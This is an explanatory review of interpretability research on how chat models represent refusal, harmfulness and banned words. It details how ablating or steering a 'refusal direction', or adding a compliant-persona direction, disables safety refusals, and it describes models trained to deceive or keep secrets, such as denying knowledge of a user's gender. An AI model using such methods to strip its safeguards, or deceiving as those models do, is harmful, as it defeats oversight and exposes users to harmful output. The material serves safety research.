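# Refusal, harmfulness and banned words in language model activations, and what a successful jailbreak changes

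## What is a direction in a model's activations, and how is one tested?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn one into a chat model by training it further on conversations, and part of that training teaches it to decline certain requests. For example, most chat models refuse to write an article that falsely accuses a politician of drug addiction. Users can also forbid things themselves, even harmless ones, as when someone asks for the capital of France and adds "do not say Paris".

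In both cases, the model is able to write something it is not supposed to write. Researchers can measure what happens inside the network in each case, and these measurements bear on two questions. The first is whether the network has a single internal representation of "forbidden" that applies to both the defamatory article and the word Paris. The second is what changes inside the network when a jailbreak works, meaning that some input gets the model to do what its training or instructions rule out. The model might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might still represent it as harmful and answer anyway.

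### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied bans such as "do not say Paris" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model that *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses as a test case, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

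A layer does not overwrite the activation that comes in. It adds to it in two steps, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Writing x for the activation of one token:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the activations of all earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + feed-forward(x_mid)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Since every step is an addition, what layer 10 adds to the stream is still available to layer 20 unless a step in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

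Attention only runs backwards, so the activation at a given token can reflect only the text up to that token. Chat software wraps each user message in a template, fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The template tokens after the message come once the model has read the whole request and before it starts to answer. They are also identical for every prompt, so differences between activations there come from the text before them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took their measurements at these tokens, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the token just before the answer as the model's "decision state". Measurements on the input, including the template, are called prompt-side, and measurements on the tokens of the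 model's answer are called response-side.

### Finding a direction and using it

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a unit vector in that space, an arrow of length 1, and researchers can measure how far along it any activation lies. They look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version that covers all or nearly all features. Experiments on a single direction need only the weak version, and only for the concept being studied.

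The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts)

u = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so u has length 1. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind for the averages and a further 32 of each to choose among layers and positions. With u in hand, three operations on an activation x are possible:

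projection: p = x · u

steering: x′ = x + αu

ablation: x′ = x − (x · u)u

The dot in x · u means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Projection measures the activation without changing it. Steering moves the activation along the direction by an amount α while the model runs, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

Suppose activations had two entries, and the average activation was (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), its length is 2, and the unit direction is (1, 0). If a new prompt has activation (2.5, 0.4), its projection is 2.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.5. The harmful average projects to 3 and the harmless average to 1, so the new prompt is closer to the harmful average along this direction. Ablation subtracts 2.5 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0.4). Steering the harmless average with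 α = 2 adds 2 × (1, 0) and gives (3, 1), the harmful average.

Ablation sets the activation to 0 on this scale, though, while activations from harmless prompts are at 1. An ablated activation is therefore not a typical harmless one, and it may be unlike anything the network normally computes. Some experimenters use an average value instead of zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists this option.

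A direction can also pick up differences other than harmfulness. Suppose the second entry in the toy example tracks prompt length, and the harmful prompts in the collection happen to be longer, so that they average (3, 2). The difference becomes (2, 1) and the unit direction about (0.89, 0.45). A long harmless prompt at (1, 2) now scores 1.79 and a short one at (1, 1) scores 1.34, although neither is harmful. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that anything else that differs between the two sets can contaminate the direction in this way. Superposition makes the problem worse, because networks store more features than they have dimensions and the features overlap.

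Steering strengths are not comparable between models. To make a model refuse, Joad and colleagues used α = 100 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. Researchers compare two directions by taking their cosine, which for unit vectors is u · v. It is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Activation space has so many dimensions that two random directions are almost perpendicular. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gives a chance level of 0.011 for Llama-3.1-70B, so a cosine of 0.5 in that model is very unlikely to be chance, though the two directions are still far from identical.

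### Other instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the request is harmful. The weights also define a direction. Training chooses this direction to separate the labels, so it may differ from the direction from one average to the other.

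The logit lens, which needs no training, takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into next-token probabilities, as the model normally does only at the end. This gives a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Zhang and colleagues describe its use on multilingual models, whose middle layers favoured English words even when the input and output were in another language. The method assumes that the middle layers and the last layer use the same coordinates, which is only roughly true.

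In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. The best-known example, again in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, uses a sentence saying that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenters scrambled the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" improbable. They then restored single activations from the intact run to see which of them made "Seattle" probable again.

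A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has entries. People can often name a feature, such as "food", by looking at the texts that activate it. The rewriting loses some information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the reconstructed and original activations in an experiment on Gemma-2-9B.

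### Information that is present and information that is used

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal strength of probing as weak and that of patching and ablation as strong. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can simply memorise word identities, which is why careful studies add control tasks with random labels. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that a probe may only recover information that was already in the input. That objection is especially strong for "do not say Paris". The prompt contains the word Paris, so a probe that detects Paris in the activations has not shown that they represent a prohibition.

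To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers change the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made it standard to remove a property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains that this test requires a comparison with removing an equal amount of random information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), taking information out tests whether it matters to the behaviour, and patching it in tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A direction can pass either test and fail the other, for instance if the network has a second route to the same result.

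Tiwari and colleagues tested how much the features a truth probe relies on differ from those the model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, took a truth probe from earlier work, and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Only 12 of the 100 features that mattered most to the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Ablating 16 features that mattered to both flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, a gap remained but was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

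A direction can also steer a model effectively when a probe detects almost nothing. Luikham trained probes to detect when Llama-3.1-70B was deceiving a user without being told to. At the last token of the prompt, the probes scored 53%, barely above chance, yet directions taken from that token were the best for steering the model towards or away from deception. *Pretty Linear Liars* describes a related failure, in which the probe's direction does not steer the model even though earlier research had established that a usable direction exists.

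Even a feature with a clear meaning may give little control over the output. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had Gemma 3 4B play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using any of a list of related words. They found the sparse autoencoder feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and steered the model away from those features, without mentioning the words in the prompt. The model followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions with no constraint, 55.7% with steering, and 91.2% when the prompt listed the forbidden words.

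Interventions need their own controls, because steering a model hard enough in any direction will change its behavior. When Luikham steered with random directions, 35% of the answers in which the model had invented facts became honest. The deception directions achieved 86% and 97%, but without the random control, a reader would overestimate how much of that effect was specific to those directions.

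### Three ways to forbid something

Developers can forbid a kind of request through training. The user who asks for the defamatory article doesn't mention a prohibition, so the model has to recognise the request as a kind it learned to decline, and it complies with its training by giving no real answer. Arditi and colleagues studied this case when they reported the refusal direction. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and ablating it stops the model from refusing.

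An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, names the banned word and applies to only one conversation, and the model still has to answer the user. The banned word is often the most natural answer, so the instruction has to overcome the model's strong tendency to say it.

The last possibility is that researchers train a secret into a model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations in which the assistant hints at one word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model must infer it from the hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also trained models to keep other secrets. One model acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it. Another obeys an encoded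 instruction without revealing it, and here the secret itself is in the prompt while the concealment comes from training.

These differences affect what a measurement can show. Finding the secret word in a model's activations is informative if the model never saw the word, but not if the prompt contains it, as with "Paris". But the model that gives hints constantly needs its word to describe it, so strong traces of the word may come from the describing rather than from the ban. Something similar may be true of prompt bans. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may have to keep representing a concept in order to avoid it. A refusal can require much less, since a stock apology needs hardly any detail about the thing refused.

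There is also direct evidence that similar behaviours involve different directions. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction taken from safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests mostly vanished, but the models still turned down roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aaliyan (2026) in which safety refusals and admissions of not knowing depended on different dominant directions. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), directions specific to each type of refusal changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

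Luikham's experiment is perhaps the closest analogy to the difference between a ban in the prompt and a ban from training, because it compares instructed deception with unprompted deception. The directions for the two kinds had cosines of 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omitted ones when measured on the response, but only 0.05 and 0.01 on the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on unprompted deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, and less well in reverse. The instructed directions were generally stronger for steering. The experiment used one model and tested deception rather than banned words. If bans behave similarly, though, a direction taken from prompts that say "do not" could work partly on a trained secret, and how well it seemed to work would depend on the token at which someone measured it.

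## Does refusal depend on a single direction?

The evidence for a single direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that controlled refusal both when they removed it from the activations and when they added it. Other groups have since reproduced this effect, but they have also found other directions that control refusal, and kinds of refusal that partly survive when the original direction is removed.

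### One direction in 13 models

Taking a difference in means at every layer, and at every template token after the request, gives many candidates. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and five such tokens, there are 160. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues needed a quick measure of refusal. They used the fact that each model opens its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens at the start of the answer, then

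refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is above 0 when the model is more likely than not to begin with a refusal. They picked the candidate direction whose ablation gave the lowest metric on harmful prompts. Adding the direction also had to push the metric above 0 on harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might represent little more than the word "I", and ablating it would block the word without affecting the decision to refuse.

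For the ablation test, they removed the direction from the activations at all layers and tokens while each model answered 100 new harmful instructions from a public benchmark. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score is the share that a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, labels safe. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The safety score fell less because an answer can contain no refusal and still be harmless. With the direction removed, Llama-3 70B responded to a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round.

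The addition test used 100 harmless instructions and added the direction at a single layer. The models then refused many of the instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous. So adding the direction did more than insert an apology, since the model also generated a reason based on harm.

Ablating the direction had few side effects in Llama-3 8B. Loss, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, rose from 0.195 to 0.213 on the model's own answers to harmless prompts. Subtracting the direction suppressed refusal equally well but raised the loss to 0.441, probably because subtraction pushes harmless activations far outside their normal range.

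These tests show that a direction with this effect exists, but not that it is the only one. The selection procedure returns the best candidate even if others would also have worked. The ablation result does not show that the direction is unique either, because if a model first detects harm, then decides to refuse and then words the refusal, interrupting any of these steps would stop the refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents, though they suggest it may be "harm" or "danger". Their prompts cannot settle this, because the harmful prompts were also the ones that the models refused. Later experiments have measured harmfulness and refusal separately.

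They also ran the base versions of four of the models, which had no chat training. Base models do not refuse by default, yet their activations were also far more aligned with the direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Chat training therefore seems to connect refusal to something the model already represents.

### Perpendicular directions and cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They adjusted a random direction step by step until ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference in means, with smaller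 side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 before any intervention, 47.8 after ablation of the difference in means and 51.4 after ablation of the optimised direction.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from n perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ and contains every direction of the form

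r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below 0 and at least one above 0

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The definition excludes negative values of λ because moving backwards along one of the vectors would weaken refusal. The researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This decline in effectiveness was steeper in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. A possible reason is that smaller models have less room for distinct directions, since the 1.5B model's activations have only 1,536 entries, compared with 5,120 for the 14B model.

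A cone could exist even if refusal depended on a single direction, u. Suppose that b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and u lies exactly halfway between them, so that its cosine with each is about 0.71. If an activation extends a distance k along u, and has no other component in that plane, ablating b₁ leaves

k × (1 − (u · b₁)²) = k × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5k

If 0.5k is too little to trigger a refusal, then ablating b₁, b₂ or any direction between them stops the model from refusing. This account is less plausible with more dimensions, because in a five-dimensional cone centred on u, ablating one of the five vectors would remove only a fifth of k.

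A better test uses directions perpendicular to the difference in means, since ablating one of them doesn't directly change the activation along the original direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one such direction still weakened the original in later layers, and that ablating the original weakened the other. This can happen because being perpendicular only keeps the directions separate at the point of the intervention. If a later feed-forward step adds to the residual stream along v when the component along a perpendicular direction r is large enough, ablating r also removes that addition.

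They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer:

cos(x, r) = cos(x after ablating v, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x after ablating r, v)

With this condition added, the search still found several directions whose ablation suppressed refusal more than ablating random directions did. Each successive direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating several together suppressed more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the original direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This suggests that the independent directions contribute to refusal in partly separate ways.

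The directions may be less independent than they seem. The researchers enforced independence only approximately, and only at the last token of the prompt. They also used the original direction to generate the answers and refusals used as training targets, so every new direction was optimised to reproduce behaviour that the original direction had caused. The search might also find a direction that can change the model's behaviour but normally plays no part in it. As a partial check, the researchers showed that adversarial suffixes could suppress one of the independent directions, so changes to the input can at least affect it.

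In informal tests described on a research forum, ablating a single direction reportedly failed to remove refusal in some newer models, including Llama 3.2 3B, while ablating several directions succeeded.

### Refusals for other reasons

These experiments all contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. Joad and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same direction when it declines for other reasons, such as when a request is incomplete or requires listening to a recording. They assembled 11 categories from four public benchmarks and computed a direction for each in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Ten of the categories shared one pool of benign prompts, so differences between their directions come from the prompts that a model should decline.

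In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were much closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for needless refusals of safe requests were roughly perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter probably does not explain them either, since every category covered many topics. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model cannot fulfil or understand.

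The researchers tested steering on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. They conclude that all the directions act as one control over refusal. But when a model refuses nearly everything, differences between the directions are hard to see. At a lower strength, α = 60, refusal of harmful prompts was still at least 94% for every direction, while refusal of benign prompts ranged from 47% to 100%. In another clear exception, steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests left it refusing 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones, about the same as without steering.

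The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The table shows Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they ablated one safety direction and tested Gemma on previously refused prompts from each category.

| Category | Benign prompts refused when steered along its direction (α = 60) | Most common reason given when steered | Refusals left in the category after ablating a safety direction |
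|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 66% | lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete request | 47% | unclear request (76%) | 34% |
| Indeterminate request | 71% | lack of ability (92%) | 45% |
| Unsupported task | 69% | lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Safety concerns | 96% | safety (56%) | 15% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | safety (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 100% | safety (72%) | 0% |
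| Inappropriate topics | 99% | safety (100%) | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100% | safety (100%) | 6% |
| General safety | 99% | safety (100%) | 11% |
| Needless refusal of safe requests | 96% | safety (60%) | 4% |

For example, when steered along the direction for unsupported tasks, the model refused to help with a theft on the grounds that it was a text-based AI without a body. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced responses saying that it did not understand. The pattern was less clear in the other two models. When Llama was steered along the direction for prompts that treat it as a person, its responses mentioned safety more often than its own limits.

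The researchers also tried to change the model's reason for refusing while keeping the topic fixed. They rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction so that each would invite a different kind of refusal, and recomputed the direction. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had little or no effect. The largest increase among them, from 26 to 33, is hard to distinguish from chance with 50 prompts.

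Some refusals in the four categories unrelated to safety survived ablation, so they must depend partly on something outside the safety direction. But ablating that direction removed more than half of the refusals in these categories, as the last column shows, so the categories also have a lot in common with safety refusals. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the researchers reused the prompts that Gemma had refused, without limiting them to prompts that the other models also refused, so neither model has a proper baseline.

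The effect of ablation also depended heavily on which prompts the direction came from. In Gemma, ablating a direction from any single category reversed at most 14% of refusals in a pool that covered all 11 categories. Joad and colleagues report that a direction from an even mix of categories reversed 70 to 87% across the three models, which they take as evidence of a shared core. In their detailed results, however, those figures belong to directions built from other selections of prompts, and the even mixes averaged 35 to 46% over five random draws. That is still well above the single-category results in Gemma, but it is weaker evidence for a shared core than 70 to 87% would be.

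Another forum experiment, on a compressed version of Llama-2-7B, compared dangerous requests with requests that broke a policy, such as asking the model to reveal hidden details of its own instructions. The safety and policy directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Ablating the safety direction made the model answer the dangerous requests, but it kept refusing the policy ones. The post offers no explanation. The policy prompts may have asked for information the model didn't have, in which case these refusals would resemble those for unsupported tasks. The experiment provides only modest support because it used one model and hand-written prompts.

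### Shared and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the 11 directions have in common. They read the activations just before the model's answer and counted how often each autoencoder feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on benign prompts that it answered. Features with a large difference between the two are candidates for a role in refusal. When they averaged the directions of the top ten features and steered Gemma with the average, the model refused 71 to 100% of harmful prompts and 65 to 100% of benign ones, depending on the category. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

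They then compared longer lists, taking the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category at three layers of Gemma. They report that roughly 880 features appear in all 11 lists at each layer. This cannot be right, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer, and every pair must share any feature that appears in all 11 lists. Most of each list is still shared, but the length of the lists may exaggerate the overlap. An autoencoder activates few features at once, so many of the 1,000 may hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

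The researchers had GPT-4 label individual features from the prompts that activated them most. Widely shared features received labels such as disinformation and requests that violate policy, while more specialised ones responded to requests for stock tips or for transcription of an audio file. The labels could change with the prompts GPT-4 was given. It labelled one shared feature as commissioned messages that harm the public when given examples from all the benchmarks, but as requests for unsupported media when given only prompts about unsupported tasks. The feature may respond to something both kinds of prompt have in common, or it may have several unrelated uses.

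Refusals appear to share a large set of features, with smaller sets for particular reasons or subjects. Joad and colleagues argue that each refusal direction is a different mixture of these features. Steering adds the whole mixture at once, which could explain why directions that look different have similar effects.

### Does the direction only track wording?

A refusal direction might reflect how refusals or requests are phrased instead of a decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, that ablating the direction only stops the model from writing its usual apology. With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B no longer used its refusal sentence to refuse, but it could still repeat the sentence word for word when asked. Although this is a single example, it rules out a complete block on those words.

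A further forum experiment raised a broader version of the objection. Its author built a direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured projections for 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. A command to write a tutorial on bombs, for instance, had a counterpart about candles. Grammatical form scored 0.64 and harmful content 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the remaining variation each factor explains. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version projected further along the direction than the harmful one.

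This direction differs from the one that Arditi and colleagues studied. They compared two sets of requests, both phrased mostly as instructions, so the contrast between commands and statements should largely cancel out. They took activations from the template tokens, whereas the forum author averaged over all the tokens of a phrase. They also confirmed by ablation and addition that their direction controls refusal, while the forum author only measured projections.

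The author anticipated part of this reply and built another direction from pairs of commands that differed only in a harmful or neutral word, but grammatical form still dominated. However, this direction was the first principal component of the differences within the pairs, the axis along which those differences vary most. The usual calculation of that component first subtracts the average difference, which is the difference in means. The result is a good reason to control for phrasing when extracting a direction, and it shows that a direction made from refusal phrases need not track harm, but it doesn't explain the ablation results.

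### A persona that suppresses refusal

Steering with a direction that was not derived from refused prompts can also suppress refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, derived a direction by contrasting instructions to adopt a compliant persona with instructions to adopt the opposite one. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding it at layer 20 still cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

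Steering made Llama comply less often than the drop in refusals suggests. Zhong and Li classified 56% of the steered answers as degenerate, their label for incoherent or only partly harmful output, and 42% as real compliance. So steering suppressed Llama's refusals but also damaged its answers in general.

To locate the effect, they added the persona direction and then ablated it at one layer at a time. Ablating it at layer 20 brought refusal in Llama back to 96.8%, as expected, because this removed the component they had just added. By layer 22, the component had passed through further layers, but ablating it there still restored refusal to 85.9%, while ablating a random direction left refusal at 1.6%. Ablating the persona direction at layer 24 brought refusal to 49.8%. Most of the suppression must therefore happen after layer 22, when later layers read the persona component from the residual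 stream.

When the researchers added the refusal direction back at layer 14, before the persona is added, refusal stayed at 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised refusal to 65.5%. They infer that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the persona prevents this from affecting the answer. The small cosines don't rule out a simpler explanation. Adding a long vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 moves the activation backwards along that direction by 18% of the vector's length. Adding the refusal direction afterwards might only offset this shift.

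Under either explanation, the experiment shows that refusal depends on what else is in the activation. It is weaker evidence for a separate personality mechanism, because the prompts used to find the persona direction included requests for facts without warnings or caveats. The direction may therefore largely represent a general readiness to comply.

### In what sense is the control single?

A simple model accounts for much of this evidence. In it, each category's direction combines a shared direction c with a part specific to that category, and the specific parts are perpendicular to c and to one another. If any two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with c. Steering by α along any of them moves the activation 0.71α along c, which is enough to cause a refusal if α is large. Ablating one of them removes only half (0.71²) of the component along c from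 another category's activation, so the language model may still refuse. That would explain why the directions found by Joad and colleagues were nearly interchangeable for steering but often poor substitutes for one another in ablation. The specific parts would then influence the reason the language model gives for refusing.

Some evidence suggests that more than one mechanism can produce a refusal. The directions for incomplete requests and for needless refusals have a cosine just below 0, so they cannot both contain a large shared part, yet strong steering along either one made Gemma refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues also found independent directions for refusal.

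In the models that researchers have tested most, one direction is therefore often enough to turn refusals of harmful requests on or off, though other directions can do it too. A single direction does not adequately describe what the model represents about why it should refuse, or how it words the refusal. Two directions can also have the same effect on refusal without sharing a meaning, so a direction that causes refusal may not be a general representation of "forbidden". For example, Gemma refuses when steered along a direction that comes from incomplete requests, even though nothing about an incomplete request is forbidden.

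## Does a model represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

To find out whether the refusal direction represents harm, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and concluded that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Later work on other models mostly supports this, though the causal evidence for Llama models is mixed and some of the geometric evidence is weaker than it looks.

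### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

The experiment compares the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of the template. The model has read the full request by both points, but the researchers expected a difference because models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request. This suggests that a refusal sometimes forms at the template tokens, after the model has processed the request.

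They sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks among them, into four groups according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Two of the groups show the intended behaviour: refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. These served as reference points. For any other activation x, the researchers measured which reference group it resembled more:

s = cos(x, refused harmful) − cos(x, accepted harmless)

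A positive s means that x is closer to the refused harmful requests. The informative cases are those where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the request, the answered harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

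Vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the grouping at the last token of the request. Models often refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, because they sound dangerous. If the activations reflected only alarming words, these requests should have grouped with the harmful ones, but they didn't.

The finding depends on measuring at the last token of the request. The researchers also measured at every template token and at the few request tokens before the last, but none of these positions sorted both misbehaving groups by harmfulness in every model. Measurements at the last request token are also noisier than those in the template, because that token differs from prompt to prompt.

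The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives another possible explanation for its clustering result. The activations at the last token of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, but with mistakes. If the model wrongly classed a harmful request as harmless at that token, it would answer the request, and the activations would form the same clusters. Clustering cannot distinguish an error-prone representation of harmfulness from a separate representation of refusal.

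A fine-tuning experiment gives some further support for the view that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Some jailbreaks also lowered the measure of refusal while the measure of harmfulness stayed high.

In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the signals for harmfulness and refusal may also appear at different times. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, probes could still detect harmfulness during the reasoning, but the feed-forward steps added most of the refusal signal only when the answer began.

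### Two directions and the angle between them

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the request. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In that model, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were also about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction.

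These low cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares directions from different tokens. A model could represent one property along different directions at different tokens, which would also produce a low cosine. Luikham's deception directions, for example, looked related or unrelated depending on the token.

Measuring both directions at the same token creates the opposite problem. When Reblitz-Richardson took both from the last token of the request, their cosine was 0.977, after rescaling each entry of the activations by its standard deviation. But the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, so the two calculations were nearly the same. Within the model's written reasoning, where the overlap is smaller, the cosine was 0.49. The layer also matters, since *HARC* (2026) found that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

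Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the two directions either. Adding either one to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them. This could happen because the harmfulness direction makes a request look harmful and the model then refuses it, or because both directions simply trigger refusals.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two explanations predict different answers. They ask the model whether a request could cause harm. For instance, they tell it that a user wants to make a cake, ask whether this could cause harm, and instruct it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They chose these words so that the model sounds as if it is agreeing when it judges a request harmful and refusing when it judges one harmless.

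Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusal words, it would have kept the answer at "No" too, so this half of the result is good evidence that the direction affects the model's assessment of the request. In the reverse test, the model answers "Certainly" when asked about a user who wants to make a bomb, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No".

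The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say that steering along it generally doesn't change the model's verdict on a harmless request. But in their bomb example, adding the refusal direction also changes "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably makes the word "No" more likely whatever the question is, since it would be strange for a refusal direction to make the model judge a bomb harmless. If so, it would also favour "No" for the cake, and could hide a small shift towards "harmful". The task shows that the two directions push the answer in opposite ways, but it doesn't rule out that the refusal direction also affects the model's assessment of harm. Neutral answer labels, such as A and B, would help separate the verdict from the wording.

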